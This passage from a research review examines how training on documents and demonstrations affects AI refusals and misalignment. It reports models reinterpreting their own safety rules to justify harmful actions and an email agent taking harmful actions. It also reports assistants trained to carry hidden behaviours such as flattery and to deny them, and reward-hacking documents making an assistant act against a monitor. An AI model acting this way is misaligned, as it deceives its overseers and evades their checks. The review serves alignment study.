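Li and colleagues say that neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the effect of combining them. That is clearly true of Qwen2.5-32B, where adding the documents to the demonstrations reduced the log-odds of a harmful action by about 2.9 nats. In Qwen3-32B, the demonstrations alone prevented most of the harmful actions, and adding the documents reduced the log-odds by only about 0.8 nats.

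The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every size and needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. At the largest sizes, however, Qwen3-32B did about equally well without the documents if its demonstrations included written reasoning. Li and colleagues note that both versions took almost no harmful actions at those sizes, so a harder test might still show a difference. The result also fits the idea that documents contribute less when the demonstrations are less ambiguous.

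#### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues used the same test to compare three ways of writing a specification with the same five rules. One version gave only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and a third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers also examined the models' written reasoning for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

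| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

An assistant with a rule against giving medical advice might similarly classify advice on treating a swollen knee as only "general information". That reading of the rule would be harder to justify if the assistant's training documents had explained that it can't examine the knee. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not test medical questions.

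Reasons might also strengthen statements against the refusal, such as a newspaper article that favours medical chatbots because many people can't see a doctor. But Li and colleagues added reasons only to rules that the demonstrations supported, so it is unknown how much reasons help a statement that the demonstrations contradict.

### Demonstrations that contradict the statements

Tice and colleagues found that documents kept much of their influence through later training that seldom concerned the same behaviour. Baines and colleagues tested the effect of including a few direct contradictions in the later training.

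They replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous dispatcher examples (2%) with examples in which the assistant chose a cheaper crew than the one the charter required. The table shows how often three models then followed the charter in new cases where the crew it required was not the cheapest. The comparison models had trained on unrelated text instead of the charter documents.

| Model | Earlier documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% contrary examples |
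|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 37% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Unrelated | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Unrelated | 22% | 8% |

In all three models, the contrary examples overrode the preference that the documents had produced. Increasing the charter documents for GLM-4.5-Air from 190 million tokens to 1 billion made little difference, and the model still followed the charter only 17% of the time after the contrary examples.

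#### The relative weight of documents and examples

The change in the log-odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest one roughly measures the influence of each kind of training. In GLM-4.5-Air with only ambiguous examples, the 190 million tokens of charter documents raised the log-odds by 2.95 nats. The 164 contrary examples, with only a few pages' worth of replies, had nearly as much influence in the opposite direction, lowering the log-odds by 2.52 nats in the model without those documents.

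The documents still had some effect after the contrary examples. GLM-4.5-Air was 1.07 nats more likely to follow the charter than the model without the documents, which is nearly twice the average shift in the 2023 medical experiment, where statements and refusals were mixed. In the two Gemma models, no clear effect remained. (The difference between 5% and 10% for Gemma 3 27B is probably noise, because Baines and colleagues trained one model per condition and the results for similar comparison models varied by several points.)

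The result is less strange than the 2% figure makes it sound, because the other 8,028 examples were consistent with both rules and so gave no evidence for the charter. Every example that did distinguish between the rules supported choosing the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues give three different figures for the total length of the contrary examples: 45,000 tokens in a caption, 80,000 in the introduction and 180,000 in an appendix. They also state that each of the 164 examples was 300 to 1,200 tokens long, which implies a total of roughly 49,000 to 197,000 tokens. The caption's figure is just below this range. The other two could be compatible if the introduction counts each example once and the appendix counts both passes through the data, since 80,000 is close to half of 180,000, but Baines and colleagues do not confirm this.

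Even the lowest figure overstates how much text the model learned to produce. The replies made up only about 2% of each example, and training adjusted the model to predict the replies alone. In each pass, this came to somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. (The 190 million tokens of documents are also a count with repetition, because the model trained on about 47.5 million tokens four times.)

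#### The reverse case

Baines and colleagues also tested the opposite conflict. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, then included 164 examples in which the assistant followed the charter at greater cost. The model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

The full results do not quite support their description of this as a reversal of the model's preference. The model followed the charter in 38% of cases, so it still chose the cheapest crew more often. Without the profit documents, the same 164 examples led the model to follow the charter 77% of the time. In log-odds, the documents therefore kept almost all of their original effect, at 2.34 nats compared with 2.52.

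This was the only case in which the researchers saw much resistance to the contrary examples. Gemma 3 27B, trained on the same kind of profit documents, went from following the charter 12% of the time to 78%. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell whether the GLM result reflects a real difference between the two directions.

#### When more of the examples take sides

When every example showed the assistant following the charter at greater cost, the earlier documents had little effect. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 92% of the time after training on the profit documents, compared with 98% after training on unrelated text. This setup is the closest parallel to a developer who demonstrates refusals across the whole range of medical questions.

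Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest were ambiguous. This mixture removed most of the documents' effect in both directions, whereas in the idealised calculation the opposing examples would cancel out and the documents would decide the outcome. The model may have learned from the mixed examples to treat the choice as arbitrary, or searched for some other feature that explained it. A developer therefore can't assume that inconsistent examples will cancel out and let the written policy determine the model's behaviour.

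Contrary examples also made GLM-4.5-Air more sensitive to price. On average, the charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. After ambiguous examples alone, the model kept following the charter even when the researchers increased this difference. After the contrary examples, it followed the charter less as the difference grew.

#### What the model says about the charter

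The contrary examples barely changed how GLM-4.5-Air discussed the charter. Baines and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice quiz on the rules and asked how it would choose a crew and, more generally, whether to follow a rule or save money. They also asked about unrelated situations, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether it would apply the charter's rules there. The versions with and without contrary examples gave similar answers throughout, although one followed the charter in 90% of its dispatching decisions and the other in 13%.

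In tests on Gemma 3 27B, telling the model to follow the charter by name produced no significant improvement, and only a prompt that listed the rules did. If the same is true of refusals, an operator who tells an assistant to "follow the medical policy" might get little benefit from the documents that taught it the policy, and would do better to write out what the policy requires.

#### A model closer to a finished assistant

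Most of the dispatcher models had received only light training as assistants. Baines and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of instruction data and no reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer.

For a more realistic test, they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the charter documents, then added the resulting changes in its weights to Google's finished chat version. After ambiguous examples, this model followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a version without the charter documents. With 2% contrary examples, the figures were 29% and 20%. (Baines and colleagues also report a gain of 34 percentage points from the documents on this model, which does not match the 20 points in their full results.)

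The documents thus had much less influence on the finished chat model, even without contrary examples, and adding those examples removed about half of that influence. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the effects on GLM-4.5-Air may be larger than those a developer would see in a product.

### A few contrary examples among many that agree

In the dispatcher experiment, the examples that did not contradict the charter were neutral. A developer's training data would normally include many examples that support the intended policy, which ought to make a few contrary ones less harmful.

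Baines and colleagues tested this with Li and colleagues' email agent. They replaced a fixed share of the good demonstration replies with misaligned replies they had generated to the same questions. With no misaligned replies, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 6% of cases if it had trained on the documents and 44% if it had not. When 2% of the replies were misaligned, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. At 20%, the model trained on the documents reached 67%, the same rate as before any of this training.

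The documents still helped at every proportion of contrary demonstrations, with an effect of about 1.4 nats when 2% were contrary. But at 2%, the model became five times as likely to take a harmful action, although the documents and the other 98% of demonstrations supported the specification. Qwen3-32B was more robust and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were contrary.

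According to Baines and colleagues, Li and colleagues report a flatter trend and describe the method as robust to contrary examples. Baines and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the starting point. In Li and colleagues' chart, the model trained on documents showed about 50% misalignment with no contrary examples, so it had little room to get worse. Elsewhere in their paper, the figure for this condition is 5%. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they measured 3%, which supports the lower figure. However, they had to recreate the contrary examples, which may differ from the originals.

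Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) studied a related method in *Constitutional midtraining*, using documents based on a constitution. According to Baines and colleagues, the documents helped in several settings but had weaker effects when a model had to resist active pressure or faced a conflict after supervised fine-tuning. This broadly agrees with the dispatcher results.

### Rules that no demonstration covers

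Documents might also teach rules that the developer never demonstrates, such as the two charter clauses left out of the demonstrations. One barred crews that had already completed three runs that week, and the other used past deferrals to break ties. The charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with these clauses to 53%, but raised Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

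About half of the charter documents contained worked examples. In a further test on Gemma 3 12B, Baines and colleagues left these out for every clause and used only documents that described the rules and the reasoning behind them. These documents are the closest thing in the study to pure statements. After ambiguous examples, the model followed the charter as follows:

| Documents | Choices that followed the charter | Shift against the model without charter documents |
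|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 22% | – |
| Descriptions only | 37% | 0.71 nats |
| Descriptions and worked examples | 65% | 1.95 nats |

Worked examples therefore accounted for more than half of the effect. The descriptions alone produced a shift close to the 0.58 nats in the medical experiment, though this may be a coincidence. The comparison models in this series ranged from 18% to 29%, so the true effect of the descriptions could be noticeably smaller or larger.

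#### Examples that never use a rule

Baines and colleagues found a different problem in a second setting, an invented version of the Python programming language called Python 4. Their documents described several new rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing logical operators in capitals. They then fine-tuned the models on sample programs that used four of the rules and never used four others. The table shows how often the models applied the four rules missing from the sample programs:

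| Model | Before the sample programs | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The models used the missing rules less as training continued, even though nothing in the sample Python programs contradicted those rules. In the dispatcher task, ambiguous examples had the opposite effect, raising charter compliance from 33% to 90%. This is probably because following the charter gave the right answer in every ambiguous example, so the model practiced applying it, while the Python programs gave no practice in the missing rules.

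Reinforcement learning gave a somewhat better result in Python. In one model that could reason and run its own code, use of the missing rules rose during training but levelled off at about 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%. The model had rarely used any of the rules at the start, so training had less rule use to reduce.

This distinction between ambiguous examples and examples that never use a rule could matter for refusals. Suppose a model has trained on statements that assistants should answer questions about knees, and its developer then fine-tunes it to refuse questions about ears and wrists. These refusals are compatible with the statements but give the model no practice answering questions about knees. In this respect, the statements are more like the missing Python rules than like the charter, and the refusals might weaken their effect without contradicting them.

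### A medical case worked through

The following thought experiment applies these results to medical refusals. The numbers are illustrations, because nobody has tested documents of this kind against refusals.

Suppose the model first trains on statements that assistants should answer questions about knees and elbows. Its developer then trains it to refuse questions about ears, wrists and other body parts. The refusals fit a rule against discussing any part of the body, and they also fit a rule that makes exceptions for knees and elbows. If the starting rate for answering questions about knees is 1%, like the median chance of "Sure" in the 2023 experiment, the shifts measured in the dispatcher task would give these results:

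| Training | Chance of answering about a knee |
|---|---|
| Refusals about other body parts only | 1% |
| With earlier statements as influential as the charter descriptions (0.71 nats) | 2% |
| With earlier documents as influential as the full charter documents (2.95 nats) | 16% |
| With the same documents and a few refusals about knees (4.40 nats back towards refusing) | 0.2% |

Even the full charter documents would not override the refusal. They had such a visible effect on the dispatcher because, without them, the model was split fairly evenly between the two rules, and Baines and colleagues had set the prices to produce that split. A model trained to refuse questions about some body parts is far from evenly split on whether to answer questions about others. Documents this influential would override the refusal only if the model would answer more than about 5% of the time without them.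 That could easily happen if the refusals in training all concerned serious symptoms and the user asked about a mildly swollen knee.

The last row suggests that a developer can fix this by including some refusals about knees. The contrary statements then lose most of their influence, and the model refuses more firmly than it would have with neither the statements nor those refusals. However, the 4.40 nats come from GLM-4.5-Air, and the finished Gemma chat model responded much less to contrary examples.

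The same sensitivity can also work against the developer. Suppose the documents and nearly all the demonstrations call for refusing medical questions, but 2% of the demonstrations give advice, perhaps because the developer took them from a general collection of helpful chats. In Qwen2.5-32B, contrary examples in that proportion raised the log-odds of harmful actions by about 1.95 nats. A shift of that size would raise the share of medical questions the model answers from 1% to about 7%, though the model might describe its policy exactly as before.

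These estimates also assume that the demonstrations come after the statements, as they did in all of these experiments. In one version of Baines and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 12B trained on the charter documents after 90% of the instruction tuning. But the dispatcher examples still came last, so the results don't show how well refusals would hold if the statements came after the demonstrations.

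## How firmly refusals survive later training

In the remaining case, the model is trained further after it has learned to refuse, as when a hospital fine-tunes a finished assistant on the hospital's own chats and manuals.

### Refusals lost to flattery

Most of the evidence on whether refusals survive later training comes from training on chats rather than statements. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 base models on 1,000 sycophantic replies, which flatter users or endorse whatever they say, mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Although these were base models, they already refused many harmful requests.

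The researchers then gave each model 296 harmful requests, once as written and once with a few sentences of social pressure. The added text expressed praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and asked for a direct answer. The models refused as follows:

| Model | Plain request, before | Plain request, after | With pressure, before | With pressure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 41.9% | 41.9% | 65.2% | 57.4% |
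| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.2% | 78.4% | 90.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 88.9% | 80.4% | 91.9% | 64.2% |

Under pressure, refusals fell by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 percentage points, or about 0.3, 1.7 and 1.8 nats. For plain requests, they fell by 0.6 to 0.7 nats in the two larger models, slightly more than the 0.58 nats by which statements shifted the medical refusals in 2023. Even the largest loss did not override the refusal, because the 35B model still refused nearly two-thirds of the requests. If a medical refusal weakened by 1.8 nats, a model that had answered 1% of questions would answer about 6%.

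Before the fine-tuning, pressure made all three models refuse more often. This may be because most of the added passages mention refusing, which suggests that an assistant might decline the request. After the fine-tuning, pressure made the two larger models refuse less often. Their refusal rates fell by eight or nine points on plain requests and by about three times as much under pressure, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the larger drop.

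The study had no comparison model trained only on ordinary instructions, so the table alone can't show whether flattery or fine-tuning in general caused the loss. Another experiment in the study partly separates the two. Wang and colleagues trained further copies on the same kinds of examples while adding a vector associated with sycophancy to the models' activations. Because the vector supplied some of the flattery, the weights had less of it to learn, and the models were less sycophantic once the researchers removed the vector. The 35B copy then refused 90.5% of the pressured requests, almost as many as before any fine-tuning, and the 9B copy's refusal rate fell less than half as far as it had without the vector.

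Training on flattering replies therefore did not have to weaken the refusals, which suggests that the learned flattery caused much of the weakening. But the vector could have affected training in other ways, and the researchers describe some of the settings as exploratory. Results for plain requests were mixed. Training with the vector raised refusals from 41.9% to 75.7% in the 2B model and from 80.4% to 85.8% in the 35B model, but the 9B model trained with the vector refused slightly fewer requests than the one trained without it.

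Some of the sycophantic replies may have directly contradicted the refusals. The researchers identified sycophancy using seven kinds of conflict between agreeing with a user and exercising judgement, including harmful requests. If the training replies covered all seven equally, about one in seven showed the model complying with a request it should have declined. In the dispatcher experiments, a 2% share of contrary examples was enough to override a preference.

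### What refusal training changes

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with their base models and found that safety training often had most of its effect on the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply has begun "Sorry, I can't", almost any language model will continue it as a refusal, so training can produce refusals mainly by making that opening more likely.

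*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows mathematically why the opening of a reply matters. When training changes the probability of a token, the effect on the model's overall behaviour depends on how often the model reaches that point in a reply. If a model opens with "Sorry" 99% of the time, a change in what it would write after "Sure" affects at most 1% of its replies. But if later training makes "Sure" the usual opening, whatever the model has learned to write after "Sure" affects most of its replies.

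Later studies suggest that refusal training need not be so shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* had already proposed protecting the early tokens during further fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 on the paper's scale with ordinary training and 9.0 with the staged version. Since 3.3 is well above zero, ordinary training evidently had some effect beyond the opening too.

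A model may also detect that a request is harmful long after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of replies and examined the model's activations there. These activations distinguished harmful from harmless content more clearly the later the marker appeared in the reply. Activations at the reply's ordinary words gave a much weaker signal. After shallow refusal training, a model may therefore still detect harm, but with little effect on its reply once the reply is under way.

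#### "Sorry" and "Sure" as a measure

These findings partly support Meinke and Evans's decision to score only the first word. If refusal training mostly changes the opening of a response, comparing "Sorry" with "Sure" measures the model's behaviour where the training had the largest effect.

The probability of "Sorry" becomes a less reliable measure of refusal when more training follows. A model fine-tuned on a company's chats might start its refusals with "Unfortunately", which would lower the probability of "Sorry" even if the model refused just as often. To catch replies that apologise and then help, Wang and colleagues judged up to 256 tokens of each reply and counted any usable help as compliance, even alongside a refusal. A study of medical refusals would ideally use both measures.

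### The claim that models drift back

Models may lose refusals because they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat training as data compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so poorer compression of a dataset means the model has moved away from it.

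Suppose a model has trained on a large pretraining set $D_1$, a small set of refusals $D_2$ and an even smaller amount of new data $D_3$. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two sets. Ji and colleagues derive the relation

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". As the new data grow, the model fits both older sets less well, but its fit to the refusals worsens about $k$ times as fast. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times the size of the refusal set, $k$ is 10,000. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

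The derivation treats the model as having trained on all three datasets combined, so it ignores the order of training. This omission is important here because, in practice, refusals are trained late, which should give them more influence than the size of their dataset implies. The result also assumes that each dataset follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation.

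#### Their experiments

The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies on replies from earlier ones, and earlier copies on replies from later ones. Training loss, a measure of prediction error, was lower for the later copies in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case). This suggests that an earlier model's replies are somewhat easier for a later model to learn, but it doesn't show that the later model would return to them without being trained on them.

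They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews shifted toward negative reviews faster at first, then more slowly. The initial shift was also faster in larger models and those with more pretraining. A parallel test with safe and unsafe replies gave similar results.

In both tests, the second set of data was the opposite of the first, so it would have changed the models' behaviour even without any pull from pretraining. These experiments do not cover new data that mostly has nothing to do with refusing, as a hospital's would.

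#### A test with ordinary data

Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' misalignment rates generally stayed where they had been at the end of post-training. If elasticity, the tendency of a model to revert to its earlier behaviour, were strong, the rates should have moved back towards their levels before post-training.

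This is good evidence that models do not always drift back, but the test was mild. The models had already trained on the multiple-choice questions, and the programming examples came from a collection related to their post-training data. The test measured misalignment rather than refusals, so refusals could have weakened unnoticed.

The content of later data clearly mattered. Tice and colleagues separately fine-tuned the same models on narrow sets of harmful demonstrations: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. All of the resulting models became misaligned in unrelated conversations, regardless of what their pretraining data contained about AI. Training on hundreds of millions of tokens of unrelated text had not had this effect.

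### Why uniform refusals may fade faster

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the variety of the refusals matters. A fine-tuning step raises the probability of the tokens in the new data and lowers the probability of tokens the model would otherwise have predicted. They call the first effect the driving force and the second the rebound force.

For the first token of a reply, the simplest version of their formula is roughly

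$$\Delta r \propto r(1-r)\left[D-r\,c_R+(1-r)\,c_A\right],$$

where $r$ is the probability of refusing and $D$ is the extent to which the new data favour refusing over answering. The term $c_R$ measures how uniform the refusals are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible opening tokens, given that the reply is a refusal, and $c_A$ is the same quantity for answers. If every refusal begins with "Sorry", $c_R$ is 1. If refusals have ten equally likely openings, it is 0.1.

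In an invented example, a model refuses 90% of the time and its answers have ten equally likely openings. The new data favour neither refusing nor answering, so $D$ is zero. If every refusal begins with "Sorry", the bracket is −0.90 + 0.01 = −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely openings, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The model that always begins refusals with "Sorry" would therefore start to lose them about eleven times as fast.

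#### Four sets of safety examples

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe replies, which ranged from a single fixed template to replies in many styles. More varied replies made the models safer initially. The researchers then trained the models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Models that had learned from less varied replies became unsafe faster, even when compared from the same level of safety.

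Ordinary data therefore did weaken safety training here, unlike in Tice and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that all the models had already trained on Alpaca before the safety examples, to learn the basics of following instructions. The later round returned them to familiar data, which could have restored their earlier behavior without any pull from pretraining. The safety training was also much smaller in scale than a commercial assistant's, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale. They present the experiments as consistent with the theory, not as direct measurements of the two forces.

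When Huang and colleagues followed safety training with opposing data, the models quickly returned to their original level however long the safety training had lasted, whereas in Ji and colleagues' experiments more initial training led to a faster reversal. Huang and colleagues also found that models trained on misaligned replies lost most of their misalignment after a few steps on harmless data. Bad behaviour from a short round of fine-tuning can therefore disappear as easily as good behaviour.

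The first training still had some effect after the behaviour had gone. When Huang and colleagues trained the models on the original data again, those with more initial training relearned the behaviour faster, although they started from similar scores. A developer who finds that medical refusals have faded may therefore need fewer examples to restore them than to teach them. Likewise, a model that seems to have stopped giving unwanted medical advice could quickly relearn to give it.

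On this account, the 12 refusals in *Tell, Don't Show*, which all began with "Sorry", look especially vulnerable to further training, but nobody appears to have tested how long their effect would last.

According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the new examples most likely to make a model revert to its earlier behaviour are those whose replies differ most from what the model itself would have said. In a hospital's data, a confident reply about treating a sprain would probably weaken the refusals more than a reply about parking charges would.

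### Statements added to a finished assistant

Manuals and newspaper articles contain no assistant replies, so training on them does not directly change the probability that a model begins its reply to a user's question with "Sorry". Any effect on refusals has to carry over from articles to chats. Huang and colleagues' full formula includes a term for how much learning at one point in a text changes the model's predictions elsewhere. This term is presumably smaller between an article and a chat than between two chats. Articles should then weaken refusals less per token than chats do, but Huang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on prompts and replies.

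#### Implanting behaviours with documents or chats

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a finished assistant, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on both kinds of data to create models with hidden behaviours for testing detection methods. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion and opposition to AI regulation, and attributed them to a fictitious model called PRISM-4.

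The researchers trained two versions of the assistant for each behaviour. They trained the first on 40,000 synthetic documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 supposedly showed the behaviour, and the second on 3,000 chats that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary chats. The documents were enough to produce the behaviour in the first version when a prompt told it to act as PRISM-4.

The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviours and measured how strongly each model showed its own behaviour. An automated system wrote 50 scenarios per model and scored the replies from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted the replies that scored at least 5. Each of the 56 models showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama model did, whether its training had started with documents or with chats.

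This does not establish which method worked better, because the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues plot for each behaviour combine the two. More importantly, the training against confessions included chats that demonstrated the behaviour, so even the models that were first trained on documents had also learned from examples by the time they were measured.

The behaviour was easier to uncover, however, in models that began with documents, which admitted to it more readily. Sheshadri and colleagues also had an AI agent investigate each model, and its most successful tool had the model continue pieces of text outside the chat format. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in about 85% of attempts on models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58%, which implies about 31% for models trained on chats. A developer could use the same approach to check whether an assistant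 has absorbed articles in favour of medical advice, but earlier experiments showed that this would not reveal whether the assistant acts on them.

The PRISM-4 prompt also limits what the result implies for an ordinary assistant. The model had learned how a named character behaves, and the prompt then told it to be that character. An article about another company's medical chatbot gives an assistant much less reason to change its own replies. Flattery also doesn't require a model to answer anything it has learned to refuse.

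#### A change that nobody intended

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, training on documents that approved of reward hacking made the assistant more likely to act against a monitoring system, even before the reinforcement learning. This unwanted side effect is the strongest sign that documents alone can change what a finished assistant does.

Jose and Stastny mixed the documents with different proportions of ordinary text, but this did not reduce the effect. They cite an earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which documents linking reward hacking with misalignment had a similar effect unless they made up only 1% of the mixture. Text about how AI systems behave would rarely make up more than 1% of a hospital's manuals or a month of news, but it easily could in a fine-tuning set about medical chatbots.

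No other misalignment test showed a similar rise at that stage, so the result gives little basis for predicting how documents in favour of medical advice would affect a refusal.

#### The missing measurement

No known study trains an assistant on statements that oppose its refusals and then measures how often it refuses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) comes closest. It describes models fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact, such as incorrect instructions for baking cakes. It also describes a small set of handwritten prompts for testing refusals. But baking instructions are not about what an AI should do, so a loss of refusals in such a model would show only that training on documents can disturb refusals, not that the content of a statement can.

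To separate these two effects, an experimenter would need at least three copies of an assistant that refuses medical questions. The experimenter would train the first on documents that favour answering questions about knees, the second on equally long documents about an unrelated topic, and the third on chats in which an assistant answers questions about knees. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of the statements' content, and comparing the first and third would show how that effect differs from the effect of demonstrations.

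## What assistants now do when asked for medical advice

OpenAI, at least, no longer wants its models to refuse every medical question, so an experimenter who needs an assistant that does would probably have to build one. Saying that assistants refuse all such questions was already a simplification in 2023, when Meta preferred a cautious answer to a flat refusal in its guidelines for Llama 2.

### OpenAI's rule for its models

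The October 2025 version of OpenAI's behaviour specification, the *Model Spec*, has a section headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Under this section, the assistant should inform users about medical, legal and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. It should also add a short disclaimer, suggest seeing a professional, or do both.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. In the approved reply, the assistant says that dizziness has many possible causes and that this pattern typically comes from orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. It also lists common reasons for the drop, suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to consult a doctor. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension," which names the same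 condition but as a diagnosis that the assistant can't confirm from a single message.

A reply can also break the rule by offering too little. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant only explains that it is not a licensed adviser and that the answer depends on the user's goals. The approved reply also declines to give direct advice, but then offers general guidance and help with the decision. The section has no medical example, but the same rule covers medical and financial advice, so a bare refusal to discuss a medical question would presumably be a violation too.

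The table applies the rule to the swollen knee and compares it with the behaviour that Meinke and Evans trained:

| Reply to a question about a swollen knee | 2023 experiment | OpenAI's 2025 rule, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with medical questions." | Intended | Violation |
| Possible causes, simple care and signs that call for a doctor | Failure to refuse | Intended |
| "You have a torn ligament." | Failure to refuse | Violation |

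OpenAI gives the rule "developer" authority, so an operator can change it but a user can't. A hospital could therefore instruct its assistant to go further, while a patient who simply asks for a diagnosis should still get the default response. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI asks the assistant to avoid diagnoses and recommendations of specific treatments or medication, and tells it never to change the subject or end the conversation.

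OpenAI has revised the document several times since. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the text around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's summary of the changes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions adjustments to "some behavioral defaults" but not medical advice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 rule is therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's policy, even if its wording has changed.

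thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. An assistant trained mainly on a description of good character would have to judge how much to say about a knee problem, so the boundary between helping and overstepping would be less explicit.

### Information, advice and the practice of medicine

"Medical advice" can mean several things. Health information is true of people in general, such as the common causes of a swollen knee. Personal advice applies that information to one user, for example by telling a runner to rest for a week. Practising medicine means diagnosing and treating patients professionally, which the law generally reserves for people with a licence. These categories overlap in conversation. OpenAI's approved answer about dizziness is worded as general information, but a user who has just described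 those symptoms will read it as an explanation of their own case.

OpenAI also publishes rules for its customers, which are separate from its rules for the model and do not stop people from asking about their own health. *Usage policies* (2026), announced on 21 October and effective from 20 November 2026, bars customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials, or automate high-stakes medical decisions without human review.

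Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI's terms barred people from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. After OpenAI updated its policies in October 2025, people on social media claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI called this false and said the model's behaviour had not changed.

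Two other sources support OpenAI's account. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that the tools would keep answering such questions and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. OpenAI had also restricted such advice before. In *API usage policy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the owner of an app that used OpenAI's model to play "an expert longevity doctor" quotes an earlier rule against tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional. Under the 2026 policy, presenting a model as a doctor could itself be a violation.

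The false rumour that "ChatGPT no longer gives medical advice" is also a real example of the kind of text this question concerns, because it is a factual claim about an AI and developers may well have collected copies of it for pretraining. Training on it would favour refusing, while training on an article praising a medical chatbot would favour answering. Even the actual policy could mislead a model if the model applied to itself a rule meant for customers. Nobody appears to have measured whether such posts affect later models.

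OpenAI has since expanded its help with health questions by launching ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health and wellness. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT's Legal and Health Advice Policy Remains Unchanged*, a page from a news aggregator, links to a report on the launch. The launch suggests that OpenAI does not want its assistant to decline such questions.

### The decline in disclaimers

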